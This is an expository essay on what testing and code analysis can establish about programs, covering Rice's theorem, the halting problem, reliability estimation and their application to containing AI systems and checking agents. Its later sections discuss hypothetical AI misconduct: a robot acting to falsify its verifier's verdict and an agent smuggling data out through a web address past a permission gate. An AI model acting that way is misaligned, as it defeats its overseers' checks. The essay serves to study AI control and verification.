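# Measuring what a machine does by testing it: behavioural tests, code analysis and undecidable properties

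## Two ways to find out what a machine does

Code analysis and behavioural testing are the two ways to find out what a machine does. Code analysis works from a finite description of the machine, such as a program text, a circuit diagram or the weights of a neural network. Behavioural testing consists of giving the machine inputs and recording its outputs. Having the code seems better, because it determines how the machine will respond to every input. Hoyrup and Rojas also note in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* that anyone who has a program's code can run it, but being able to run a program does not give anyone its code. Engineers call the ability to run a program without seeing its code black-box access.

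Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can achieve, shows that no general procedure can read an arbitrary program and tell whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Yet a tester can often estimate how a program behaves from a few thousand runs. Some other properties would almost never show up in testing, but a reader of the code can settle them with certainty.

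### Programs that answer and programs that do not

A program is a finite text that specifies, step by step, how to turn an input into an output. When the inputs and outputs are whole numbers, the program computes a mathematical function, a rule that assigns outputs to inputs. The standard model of a program is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. Alan Turing described it in 1936 and called it an "automatic machine". *Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) credits the present name to a review by the logician Alonzo Church. Turing machines are slow and clumsy, but they can compute whatever a program in an ordinary programming language can, so a theorem about what they cannot do also holds for ordinary programs.

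Some programs never answer. Here is one:

```
while n is not 0:
    n = n - 2
return 0
```

On input 6, the program counts down through 4 and 2 to 0 and returns 0. On input 7, it passes through 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 and never stops. A function that has a value on every input is called total, and the one this program computes is called partial because it has no value on some inputs. Someone who runs the program on input 7 without seeing the code cannot tell it from one that is just slow, and much of the theory comes from this difficulty.

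### Code and behaviour

Compare two programs that do always answer. Program A is one line long:

```
return n * n
```

Program B adds up the first n odd numbers:

```
total = 0
for k from 1 to n:
    total = total + k + k - 1
return total
```

On input 4, program A multiplies 4 by 4 and program B adds 1, 3, 5 and 7. Both return 16. They also agree on every other whole number from 0 up, because the first n odd numbers add up to n². Their code differs, but their behaviour, meaning what an outside observer can record, is the same. Anyone can lengthen a program with instructions that have no effect, so every function that has one program has infinitely many. No single algorithm can identify exactly which programs compute even a function as simple as adding 1 to the input, an example discussed in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025).

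A property is behavioural if any two machines that behave alike either both have it or both lack it. Examples are returning 16 on input 4, answering on every input, and never returning a number above 1,000. If program A has such a property, so does program B. A textual property is a property of the code itself, such as being shorter than 50 characters, containing a loop, or using the multiplication sign. Programs A and B differ on all three. Logicians also call behavioural properties semantic or extensional, and textual ones syntactic or intensional. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) gives a formal definition for programs that either accept an input or fail on it. In this definition, L(M) is the set of inputs on which program M runs without crashing or reporting an error. A set S of programs is a semantic property if, whenever L(M) = L(N), S contains both M and N or neither.

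A tester can measure running time with a stopwatch, but two programs with the same outputs can have different running times, as program B does when it takes longer than program A on large inputs. A property that depends on the number of steps is therefore not behavioural in the strict sense, and the theorem about behavioural properties does not cover it.

### Deciding

A property is decidable if a single procedure always finishes with the correct yes or no answer for every machine in the class under study. For example, whether a program's text contains a loop instruction is decidable, because a procedure can read the whole text and check. A property is undecidable if no such procedure exists, so faster computers or cleverer programmers cannot make it decidable.

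Some properties are confirmable but not decidable. A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every machine that has it and never outputs "yes" for a machine that lacks it, though it may run for ever on a machine that lacks it. For example, "answers on input 7" is confirmable, because a procedure can run the machine on 7 and output "yes" if it answers. It is not decidable, because no procedure can do this and also output "no" for every machine that never answers. The opposite property, "runs for ever on input 7", is not even confirmable.

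A question about programs is undecidable when no single procedure can answer it correctly for all of them, though people easily misread this as a statement about a particular machine. For any one program, either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" correctly reports whether the program answers on input 7. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) similarly cautions that the general theorem does not rule out deciding the matter for a particular function. For example, a line of algebra proved above that program B squares its input.

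### Measuring

Measurement is more modest. It gives an estimate for the particular machine being tested, with a stated error, based on a finite number of tests with inputs from a stated source.

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, illustrate the difference with an aircraft's terrain warning system. Suppose that testers find a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain at which the warning sounds too late. That settles the question of whether the system works on all inputs: it does not. It leaves open how often the fleet meets such conditions, which is what a certification authority also needs to know. Ray and Thakkar define the reliability of a program P as

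μ = Σ D(x) · φ(P(x)),

where the sum runs over all inputs x, D(x) is the probability that x occurs in use, and φ is 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. Verification asks whether any failing input exists. Reliability estimation asks how much probability the failing inputs carry between them. The tester must deliver an interval that contains μ with probability at least 1 − δ and that is no wider than 2ε, for a δ and an ε chosen in advance. Either demand is trivial without the other, since the interval from 0 to 1 always contains μ and a bare guess has no width at all.

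The probabilities D(x) form the test distribution, and a measurement means little without them. Ray and Thakkar's toy example is a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. They draw inputs from a distribution that strongly favours small numbers. Only about one draw in 176 reaches 50, so the fault can affect at most 0.6% of inputs. If the same monitor receives mostly large numbers, that bound no longer holds, even though the code is unchanged.

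Böhme (2019), in *MCPA*, lists the conditions for an estimate of this kind. Every run must end, the tester must be able to see whether the property held, the runs must be independent draws from one distribution, and that distribution must match the uses that matter. None of these conditions concerns how the program works inside, and Böhme counts a trained neural network among the programs that qualify. The last condition is probably the easiest to break. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, observes that research teams often choose the problems they test their own method on, so a supposed average can actually be a best case.

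Sometimes no generator can produce exactly the inputs a test needs. For example, a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, should not crash when given a program that would run for ever. Testing this fully would require a generator that produces all such programs and no others, and *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* shows that none exists. Testers can generate some of these programs, but this tests a weaker property.

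### Four cases

Decidability and ease of measurement are independent of each other, and all four combinations occur.

| | Easy to measure, at least approximately | Hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Decidable** | The program answers 1 on input 0 within 100 steps | A circuit with 64 input bits outputs 1 on some input |
| **Undecidable** | The share of everyday inputs that the program answers | The program never performs a forbidden action on any input |

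To test whether a program *answers 1 on input 0 within 100 steps*, we can run it on 0, stop it after 100 steps and check whether it has answered 1. If the program involves no chance, one test is enough to decide without error, and the same test is a decision procedure for every program. Without the time limit, the property becomes behavioural and undecidable.

Consider whether a circuit with 64 input wires and one output wire outputs 1 on some input. The circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates and always gives an answer. The property is decidable because there are only 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 quintillion, though trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. If exactly one input produces a 1, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of hitting it. Random tests can establish that the share of such inputs is tiny, but not that it is zero. Someone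 reading the circuit diagram may see the answer at once, for instance if the circuit only compares its input with a stored password. Reading can also take far longer. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which concerns the checking of AI agents' plans before they run, describes a finite class of plans m bits long on which a checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps, and concludes that "finite does not mean feasible".

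No procedure can read an arbitrary program and decide whether it eventually answers more than, say, 90% of everyday inputs. But a tester can draw 10,000 everyday inputs at random, allow ten seconds for each and count the answers. However complicated the program, the measured share has at least a 95% probability of being within 1.4 percentage points of the true share answered within ten seconds. It may understate the share the program would eventually answer, because the count leaves out later answers.

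One observed violation refutes the claim that a program never performs a forbidden action, but no number of clean runs establishes it, because there are always more inputs to try and later steps to wait for. Böhme calculates that if none of the 86.4 billion requests that Netflix handled in a day in 2018 exposed a security flaw, one could be 99% confident that the chance per request was below 5.3 in 100 billion. That bound still allows four or five incidents a day. Fixing a time limit in advance does not solve the problem, since a program can misbehave one step after the limit. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* includes a simulation that sets each checker against a plan of its own, and only the checker that used the whole budget of steps reached the right verdict.

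### Where the question came from

The study of what code can reveal began with a problem in logic. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a general method for deciding whether a statement of first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, is provable. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) proved that this problem, the *Entscheidungsproblem*, "can have no solution". To prove this, he showed that no procedure can determine from an arbitrary machine's rule table whether the machine will ever print a given symbol. In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to all non-trivial behavioural properties.

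In 1956, Edward Moore considered the opposite situation, in which an experimenter can feed inputs to a sealed machine and watch its outputs but never see its rules. Moore asked what such experiments can establish when the machine has only finitely many internal states. Software engineers still face the limits of this setting. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) explains that a model learned from outside is never certain to be correct without strong and usually unrealistic assumptions, such as a known upper bound on the number of states. Its aim is therefore to find bugs quickly.

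A third line of work tries to measure how able a machine is. Its best-known ancestor is Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, describe the basic idea as checking whether a machine has a behavioural property by comparing it with a reference subject that certainly has it. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), dropped the human reference. They defined intelligence as average performance over a vast range of computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones, and proposed to approximate it by sampling. Hernandez-Orallo, Dowe and Hernandez-Lloreda (2022) extend the programme to what they call the machine kingdom, which includes animals, humans and groups as well as artificial systems. Part of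 the motive for testing behaviour is practical. Hernández-Orallo reports that inspecting the algorithm works for relatively simple systems, such as a program for noughts and crosses, and that evaluators turn to behaviour as systems grow more complex and less predictable. As Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues note, an average over infinitely many possible tests requires a distribution. Somebody has to choose that distribution, a drawback that Ray and Thakkar's monitor also illustrates.

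## Why no procedure can decide behaviour from code

A program halts on an input if it stops and gives an answer. The halting problem is the task of telling, from a program's code and an input, whether the program halts on that input. No procedure can do this for all programs. Therefore, no procedure can decide any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

### The program that does the opposite

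A program is a text, so one program can take another program's text as its input, as a compiler does. Suppose someone has written a procedure `halts(p, x)` that always finishes, and that correctly returns "yes" or "no" to the question whether program p halts on input x. Then anyone can write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "yes":
        loop for ever
    else:
        return 0
```

This program takes a text p, uses `halts` to check whether p halts when given its own text, and does the opposite. If `contrary` is run on its own text and `halts` returns "yes", `contrary` loops for ever, so "yes" was wrong. If `halts` returns "no", `contrary` returns 0 and stops, so "no" was wrong. `halts` always finishes, so it must return one of these answers. Since both are wrong, no such procedure exists.

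The argument holds however `halts` works, whether it reads the code, runs it for a trillion steps, or does both. Randomness does not help either. Tomás Pérez-Acle shows in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a randomised procedure that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program would yield a deterministic one.

Each candidate procedure fails on a program made specifically for it, though that program's behaviour may be easy to determine by other means. For example, the candidate that returns "no" to every question is wrong about its `contrary` program, which anyone reading the code can see always returns 0.

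### From halting to every behavioural property

Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial behavioural property, meaning one that at least one program has and at least one lacks. The proof shows that a decider for any such property could be used to solve the halting problem.

Take the property "always returns an even number", meaning that the program answers every input and every answer is even. Suppose a procedure `always_even` decides it. Someone now brings a program a and an input i, and wants to know whether a halts on i. We write a new program:

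```
t(n):
    run a on i
    return 2 * n
```

The program t contains the texts of a and i. Its first line runs a on i and ignores the result, and its second line doubles the input n. If a halts on i, t returns an even number for every input. If a does not halt on i, t never gets past its first line and returns nothing. So `always_even(t)` is "yes" exactly when a halts on i. We don't have to run t to get this answer, because we only give its text to the decider, which always finishes. That would solve the halting problem, so `always_even` cannot exist.

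The general proof follows the same steps. Let P be any non-trivial behavioural property, and let the silent program be one that loops for ever on every input.

1. Suppose that the silent program lacks P. Some other program g has P, because P is non-trivial.
2. Given a and i, write a program t that first runs a on i and then does with its own input whatever g does.
3. If a halts on i, t behaves exactly like g and so has P. If a does not halt, t behaves exactly like the silent program and so lacks P.
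4. A decider for P, applied to t, therefore tells us whether a halts on i.

If the silent program has P, choose a program g that lacks P. Then t has P exactly when a never halts, so the meaning of each verdict is reversed. For example, the silent program has the property "never returns an odd number" because it returns nothing. For this property, the second line of t can be `return 1`.

Step 3 uses the assumption that P is behavioural. The texts of t and g differ, so a textual property, such as being one line long, could hold for one but not the other.

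The method also works for questions that look much simpler than they are. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists several: whether a program accepts any input at all, whether it accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should, and whether two programs halt on the same inputs.

The theorem's scope depends on how behaviour is defined. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* states it for programs that accept some inputs, where behaviour means only the set of accepted inputs. Under this definition, rejecting an input and running for ever on it count as the same behaviour, so this form of the theorem does not address whether a program runs for ever on some input. That question is also undecidable, but showing this requires a separate proof or a definition of behaviour that includes whether the program halts.

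### Two meanings of "most properties are undecidable"

The common claim that most properties of programs are undecidable can mean two things, one much weaker than the other.

The weaker claim follows from a counting argument. Every program is a finite text, so we can put all programs in a numbered list p₁, p₂, p₃, …, with the shortest first. Every decider is a program, so we can also list the deciders as D₁, D₂, D₃, …. We can then define a set S that contains pₖ exactly when Dₖ outputs "no" for pₖ. For every k, S differs from the set that Dₖ decides on whether pₖ is a member, so no decider decides S. The same construction shows that no numbered list can contain every set of programs, so there are more such sets than deciders, in the same sense that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Almost every set of programs is therefore undecidable. Pérez-Acle similarly argues that any fixed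 pair of languages for writing down what is allowed and what is forbidden leaves some norm without an exact description.

The counting argument does not show that any property people care about is undecidable. Descriptions, like programs, are finite texts, so almost all undecidable sets are impossible to describe, and every property anyone has ever named might still be decidable.

Rice's theorem proves that no procedure can decide a behavioural property for every program, unless all programs have the property or none do. This does not mean that most programs are hard to judge. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small programming language to see whether each ever performs a forbidden action. Methods that give a verdict only on conclusive evidence certified 98.2% of them and made no mistakes. Forbidden actions can be harder to find in longer programs,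 so this figure should not be applied to ordinary software.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not rule out deciding how *one given program* behaves, although this can be as hard as any problem in mathematics. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The code is short and easy to read, and the conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but proving the program safe would require proving the conjecture.

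*Textual properties* are also outside the theorem, and many of them, but not all, are decidable. Matthew Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* considers the property "has exactly n states and answers every input". It is textual because a machine with more states can behave in the same way. No single procedure can decide it for every n. If one could, we could set n to the number of states in any machine and use the procedure to find out whether that machine answers every input, which is undecidable. Fox also proves that an undecidable behavioural property remains undecidable if finitely many programs are added as exceptions. If a procedure could decide the enlarged set, we could decide the original set by also checking each program against a list of the additions.

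A third way out is to *restrict the programming language*. Suppose a language has only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Every program in it halts, so the halting problem disappears. Behavioural properties can nevertheless remain undecidable. Consider this program, which such a language can express:

```
u(n):
    run a on i for n steps
    if a has halted by then: return 1
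    else: return 0
```

It always halts, and it returns 0 on every input exactly when a never halts on i. So no procedure can decide, even for this language, whether a program always returns 0. Such programs compute the primitive recursive functions, which are the subject of *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015). A guarantee that programs halt makes the question decidable only if the set of inputs is also finite or the language is weaker still.

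Every behavioural property of the kind discussed here is decidable in principle for finite machines. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ configurations, so a checker can follow it on a fixed input until it stops or repeats a configuration, in which case it will loop forever. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 machines of a three-state type exactly, finding 1,850 safe and 894 unsafe. But a checker that is always right about m-bit programs must use more than roughly m bits. Otherwise, an m-bit program could use the `contrary` trick, running the checker on itself and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Putting a time limit on programs also makes these questions decidable, though the computation required depends on the limit.

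### Analysers that may answer "don't know"

The last way around undecidability, and the one engineers use most, is to let the analyser sometimes answer "don't know". It can then always finish and still be sound, meaning that it never approves a program that lacks the property.

A simple checker for "never returns an odd number" tracks only whether each quantity is even, odd or unknown. It applies rules such as "an even number times anything is even" and "odd plus odd is even". For `return 2 * n`, it multiplies even by unknown, gets even, and accepts the program. For `return n * (n + 1)`, it multiplies unknown by unknown and returns "don't know". The second program also never returns an odd number, because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even.

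A better analyser would consider even n and odd n separately, and would approve both. But however much it is improved, an analyser that always finishes and never approves a bad program will miss infinitely many good ones. If it missed only finitely many, its makers could add those to a list, and the property would be decidable.

Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound checker fails to approve, where safe means never performing a forbidden action. The program searches for a certificate with which the checker would approve this very program, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can obtain its own text to do this. A sound checker can never approve the program, because the program would then find the certificate and perform the action. The search therefore never succeeds, and the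 program is safe. It is also short, only a fixed amount longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle built such programs against four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, adding fewer than 950 characters each time. None of the checkers approved its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

How much does it matter that some good programs are refused? That depends on which programs the user needs. Pérez-Acle makes this precise by distinguishing the permitted programs, P, from a smaller set O of obligatory ones, which the gatekeeper must let through. A separator is a set A that contains everything in O and nothing outside P:

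O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The gatekeeper admits the programs in A and doesn't have to determine whether any others are safe. A must be decidable if the gatekeeper has to reach a verdict on every program, but need only be confirmable if it may never reach one on some programs. Suppose the only obligatory programs are those with two instructions, one to load a number and one to return it. A gatekeeper can recognise these by their text, and none of them breaks the rule. But if every safe program is obligatory, A must equal P, and no such gatekeeper exists for a rule that forbids an action.

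One separator in use is the verifier in eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the core of an operating system, called the kernel. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it is safe, and the recipient only has to check the proof. That check always finishes, even though the search for a proof may not. This method also excludes infinitely many safe programs, because they have no proof of the accepted kind.

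Crude separators can reject many safe programs. The simplest separator for the forbidden action admits a program only if the action appears nowhere in its code. On Pérez-Acle's finite machines, this rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. These rejections result from the crudeness of the rule rather than from undecidability, since finite machines can be classified exactly.

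### Containing a superintelligence

Several authors have drawn conclusions about AI from these theorems. Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether a control program could stop a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than the best human minds, exactly when its action would harm people. They construct a program that runs a Turing machine T on an input I in isolation and then harms people. The program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so a procedure that could decide from code and input whether a program will do harm would solve the halting problem.

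This is correct as a theorem about all programs. Applying it to a superintelligence requires also assuming that the machine can simulate any Turing machine, that its input can be any input such a machine could take, and that its language contains a harmful operation. These assumptions do not seem to be enough to make the question undecidable for one particular machine. A machine could simulate every program and still never pass from a simulation to a harmful act, whatever its input, so the verdict "harmless" would always be right for it. For the question to be undecidable, the machine would also have to obey inputs of the form "run this, and if it ends, do harm".

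The result also depends on the definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to let the machine act whenever there is no reason to predict harm. A gatekeeper that blocks everything contains the machine but does not meet this definition, and neither does one that blocks somewhat too much. The theorem rules out only exact containment. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions remain, with an error rate that can be made arbitrarily small but not zero. They do not add that all the errors can be on the cautious side.

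They answer this kind of objection on practical grounds. Formal verification works only on highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, and they think a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted that much. That may be right, but it is a judgement about engineering, and neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's supports it. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the preprint of the same article, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) observe that people confidently use billions of programs without any proof of safety, but doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

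### Fox's objection

Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to whether a machine displays superintelligence, and conclude that we might not even know when such a machine has arrived. Fox objects that the theorem covers only properties that depend on inputs and outputs alone. Speed is surely part of intelligence. Fox argues that if ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers. A property that depends on running time is not behavioural in the strict sense.

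Fox treats morality the same way, because a driverless bus that takes too long to decide whom to spare has in effect chosen. For containment, Fox would require that a machine leak nothing during its computation or in its output. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it and then compute as before, and anyone watching the tape would learn the secret. Fox agrees that containment is undecidable if it is defined by outputs alone.

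The objection to using Rice's theorem is correct, but it doesn't provide a decision procedure, and undecidability can often be proved directly from the halting problem instead. Suppose a is a program, i is its input, and an intelligent machine is altered so that, on an input n symbols long, it first runs a on i for n steps and never responds if a has halted by then. If a never halts, the altered machine is as good as the original apart from a modest delay. If a does halt, the altered machine fails on every sufficiently long input. Any definition of intelligence that allows the delay but not the failure to respond is therefore undecidable, even if it includes requirements about speed. The halting argument about harm also holds under Fox's stricter definition of containment, as long as the preliminary computation leaks nothing.

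Fox writes that it is unproven whether intelligence is decidable, and that superintelligence, as far as anyone knows, "may well be decidable". Either could be decidable only if its definition blocked this construction. A definition that depended only on a machine's responses to finitely many inputs, each with a time limit, would block it.

### Robots and agents

A robot's control program reads its sensors, acts, and repeats the cycle for as long as the robot runs. It is not meant to halt, so Rice's theorem does not apply directly. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) prove a counterpart in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*. Their robot simulates a few steps of some Turing machine in each cycle and switches behaviour if that machine halts. If an idle robot has the property, the robot idles until the switch and then behaves like a robot that lacks it. If an idle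 robot lacks the property, the robot behaves like one that has it until the switch and then idles. In both cases the robot has the property exactly when the Turing machine never halts.

The proof needs a robot with unlimited memory, or one that can hand the simulation to an outside computer. It also needs the property to be "regular", which means that a bad record must stay bad if the robot idles first, and that if idling for ever is bad, it must still be bad after any earlier activity. Many prohibitions meet both conditions, but some ordinary duties do not. "Waits ten cycles before moving" fails the first, because idling first can make a bad record good. "Reports its position at least once" fails the second, because a robot that reports once can then idle for ever and still comply. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen regard legal and ethical conduct as plainly regular, but a legal code may well contain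 duties like these.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's second theorem concerns a verifier that has the robot's program and can also test the robot for a finite time. The robot waits until the verifier has stopped and given its verdict, then acts so as to make the verdict false. This result does not require unlimited computing power, but it does require that the robot can see the verdict and that the verifier would reach the same verdict in every possible test session, a demand that they themselves call quite strong. They conclude that the results rule out "ethical governors", devices that keep a robot from acting wrongly while it runs. That seems to go too far, because a governor that can judge each action as it comes up, and block it, does not need a verdict on the whole program.

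McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, applies this difference to AI agents that send emails, query databases and call other software. McCann counts these actions as part of a program's behaviour, so by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its actions will always comply with a policy. The argument assumes that agents may write programs in a general-purpose language, as many can. The theorem does not cover a filter that examines one finished message, so McCann argues instead that such filters fail because nobody can formally specify what a harmful message is.

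McCann's remedy is to let programs compute anything but give them no direct means of acting. A program can only issue requests in a fixed format, and a gate checks whether each request has the required permission. Whether it does is decidable, because it is a textual property of the request. The protection this gives depends on the gate's rules. In McCann's example, an agent smuggles data out by hiding it in a web address. The gate would receive this request, but it would need a rule that recognises the hidden data in order to stop it.

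### Designs that permit an exact check

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, that is, does what its makers intend. They propose building systems for which the question is decidable. In their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they explain that a basic neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If its input is L bits long, a checker can try all 2ᴸ inputs and submit each output to a judge function, which returns true or false.

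The proposal needs both halting and a fixed input length. Melo and colleagues sometimes write as though halting were enough, but the program u above shows that it is not. Computing time is also an obstacle. They suggest 2⁸⁰ as a tractable number of steps, which would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second, though only two weeks at a billion billion. An input of 80 bits holds ten characters of plain text.

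Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding design that does not check the network at all. The judge examines each output as it appears, and the system replaces any output that fails with a harmless default, so every final output satisfies the judge by construction. They recognise that the main difficulty is still writing a judge that captures what people want.

A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. Nothing ensures that it ever will, so operators impose a maximum length. This limit guarantees that each call to the model ends, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may still run forever. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state.

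Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such designs secure too little. One fixed finite system can be checked, though perhaps not in any feasible time, but this does not provide a guarantee for all finite systems. The reply relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The theorem is linked to halting because a program halts exactly when a finite record of its completed run exists. Confirming that no finite structure is such a record would therefore confirm that the program never halts.

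Gumbau Mezquita argues that we need a guarantee for all finite systems because an advanced AI would rewrite itself and might turn into any of them. No procedure can tell in general whether a safe program's next version will also be safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, applied to the rule by which a system changes. The result holds for arbitrary rules, but designers can choose the rule. They can have a system adopt a new version only if it comes with a checked proof of safety, though it will then refuse some safe versions, which is why Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code as a sacrifice. A system can also have a lasting certificate while its behaviour keeps changing, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes from the undecidability result that it must first stop changing. For example, a program could replace `return 2 * n` by `return 4 * n`, then by `return 6 * n`, and so on forever, and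 every version would always return an even number.

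## What running a machine can prove, and what its code adds

A tester who runs a program for a finite time has a finite record: the inputs tried, the answers received and the runs still going. This record can permanently prove some facts, such as that the program returned 16 on input 4. But no finite record can prove that a program answers every input, or that it never returns an odd number. For programs that may run for ever, the Rice–Shapiro theorem of 1956 shows that a tester can confirm, by running the program, any behavioural property that a procedure can confirm from the code.

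### The Rice–Shapiro theorem

Let a table be a finite list of inputs with one answer for each, such as "4 gives 16, 5 gives 25". A program matches the table if it gives those answers on those inputs, whatever it does on others. *The Rice-Shapiro theorem in Computable Topology* (2017) states the theorem as an equivalence for partial functions, whose programs may run for ever on some inputs. A behavioural property of such functions is confirmable if and only if some procedure can produce a list of tables, possibly endless, such that a program has the property exactly when it matches at least one of them. Hoyrup and Rojas write such a property as a possibly endless row of alternatives, each a finite set of equations like f(4) = 16 and f(5) = 25.

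One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Given the list, a tester can run the program without seeing its code, trying the inputs of T₁, T₂ and so on a few steps at a time in rotation, and output "yes" as soon as the answers match every entry in one of the tables. For example, "answers at least ten inputs" is confirmable because a procedure can list all tables with ten entries.

The other half depends on the fact that no procedure can confirm that a program runs for ever for every program that does. Such a procedure, combined with running the programs, would solve the halting problem.

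Now suppose that some procedure, the confirmer, outputs "yes" for exactly the programs that have a property P. Then *extra answers never remove P*. To see this, suppose that f has P, that g repeats all of f's answers and adds some more, and that g lacks P. Given any program a and input i, we can write:

```
t(n):
    run f on n and a on i, in alternate steps
    if f answers first: return its answer
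    if a halts first: run g on n and return its answer
```

If a never halts on i, t behaves like f and has P. If a halts on i, t behaves like g and lacks P, because any answers t has already given while following f are also g's answers. A "yes" for t would therefore confirm that a never halts on i, which no procedure can do for every a and i.

It is also true that *a finite part of the behaviour is always enough for P*. Suppose that f has P, but that no program giving only finitely many of f's answers has it. Then we write:

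```
t(n):
    run a on i for n steps
    if a has halted by then: loop for ever
    else: return f(n)
```

If a never halts, t behaves like f and has P. If a halts after 1,000 steps, t can answer only inputs below 1,000, so it gives a finite part of f's answers and lacks P. Again, a "yes" for t would confirm that a never halts.

We use these two facts to build the list. For each table, we write a program that looks up its answers in the table and runs forever on all other inputs. We run the confirmer on all these programs in rotation and list each table whose program gets a "yes". Any program that matches a listed table has P, because extra answers never remove P. The list also contains a match for every program with P, because some finite part of the program's answers is enough to guarantee P.

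The theorem implies that "answers every input" is not confirmable, because no finite table covers every input. "Leaves some input unanswered" is not confirmable either, because extra answers can remove it. Rice's theorem also follows. If a property is decidable, both it and its opposite are confirmable. The silent program, which answers nothing, has one of the two. Every other program only adds answers, and adding answers cannot remove a confirmable property, so a decidable property holds for every program or for none.

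### Three rules for programs that act

The programs considered so far only return answers. A program written by an AI agent may also send messages and take actions along the way, and it may do so without ever finishing. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* extends the theorem to such programs. Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who has to enforce one of three rules:

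- The program must never perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe, when run on input 0.
- The program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives.
- The program must eventually answer every request. There is no deadline, and the quality of the answer doesn't matter.

An observer sees each run's actions, publications and final answers in order but has no clock, so cannot tell a run that has stopped without answering from one that is still going.

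| Rule | Can a procedure confirm violations? | Can a procedure confirm compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | Yes | No |
| Publish the same whatever the secret | No | No |
| Answer every request | No | No |

The gatekeeper can confirm a violation of the first rule by running the program and waiting for the forbidden action. The gatekeeper cannot always confirm compliance, because a program can run another program a on an input i and open the safe only if a halts. Alfonseca and colleagues used the same construction, with harming humans in place of opening the safe.

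For the second rule, some leaks are easy to confirm. If the reports for the two memos differ in their first word, both words are on record and the program has broken the rule. But a program can also leak by publishing less in one case than in the other:

```
v(secret):
    if secret = 0: publish 0
    else: run a on i, then publish 0
```

If a never halts on i, the report is "0" for one memo and empty for the other, so the program breaks the rule. If a halts, the reports are the same. A procedure that confirmed every violation would therefore confirm every case where a never halts on i, which no procedure can do. No procedure can confirm every case of compliance either, because a program that runs a on i and then publishes the secret complies exactly when a never halts.

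The third rule requires infinitely many answers, so no finite record can confirm that a program complies. For example, a program that answers request n only if a has not halted within n steps complies exactly when a never halts. A finite record can't confirm a violation either. A program that runs a on i before answering any request never answers if a never halts, but no such record can distinguish it from a program that is merely slow.

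Pérez-Acle's general theorem covers every rule that depends only on what the observer can see. It uses finite patterns in place of tables of answers. Each pattern assigns a finite sequence of events to each of finitely many inputs. The class of permitted programs, or of forbidden ones, is confirmable if and only if some procedure can list patterns so that the class contains exactly the programs whose runs begin with one of them. The proof has the same two parts as before, but when *a* halts and the test program has to start behaving like another program, it may already have published something. It therefore runs the other program from the beginning and hides as many events as the observer has already seen.

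So every rule of this kind that permits some programs and forbids others has at least one class, the permitted programs or the forbidden ones, in which no procedure can confirm membership. The silent program belongs to one of these classes. If membership in that class could be confirmed, the class would contain every program, because every program does at least what the silent program does. The silent program complies with the first two rules and breaks the third, which gives one "No" in each row of the table. The other entries for the second and third rules need the separate arguments above.

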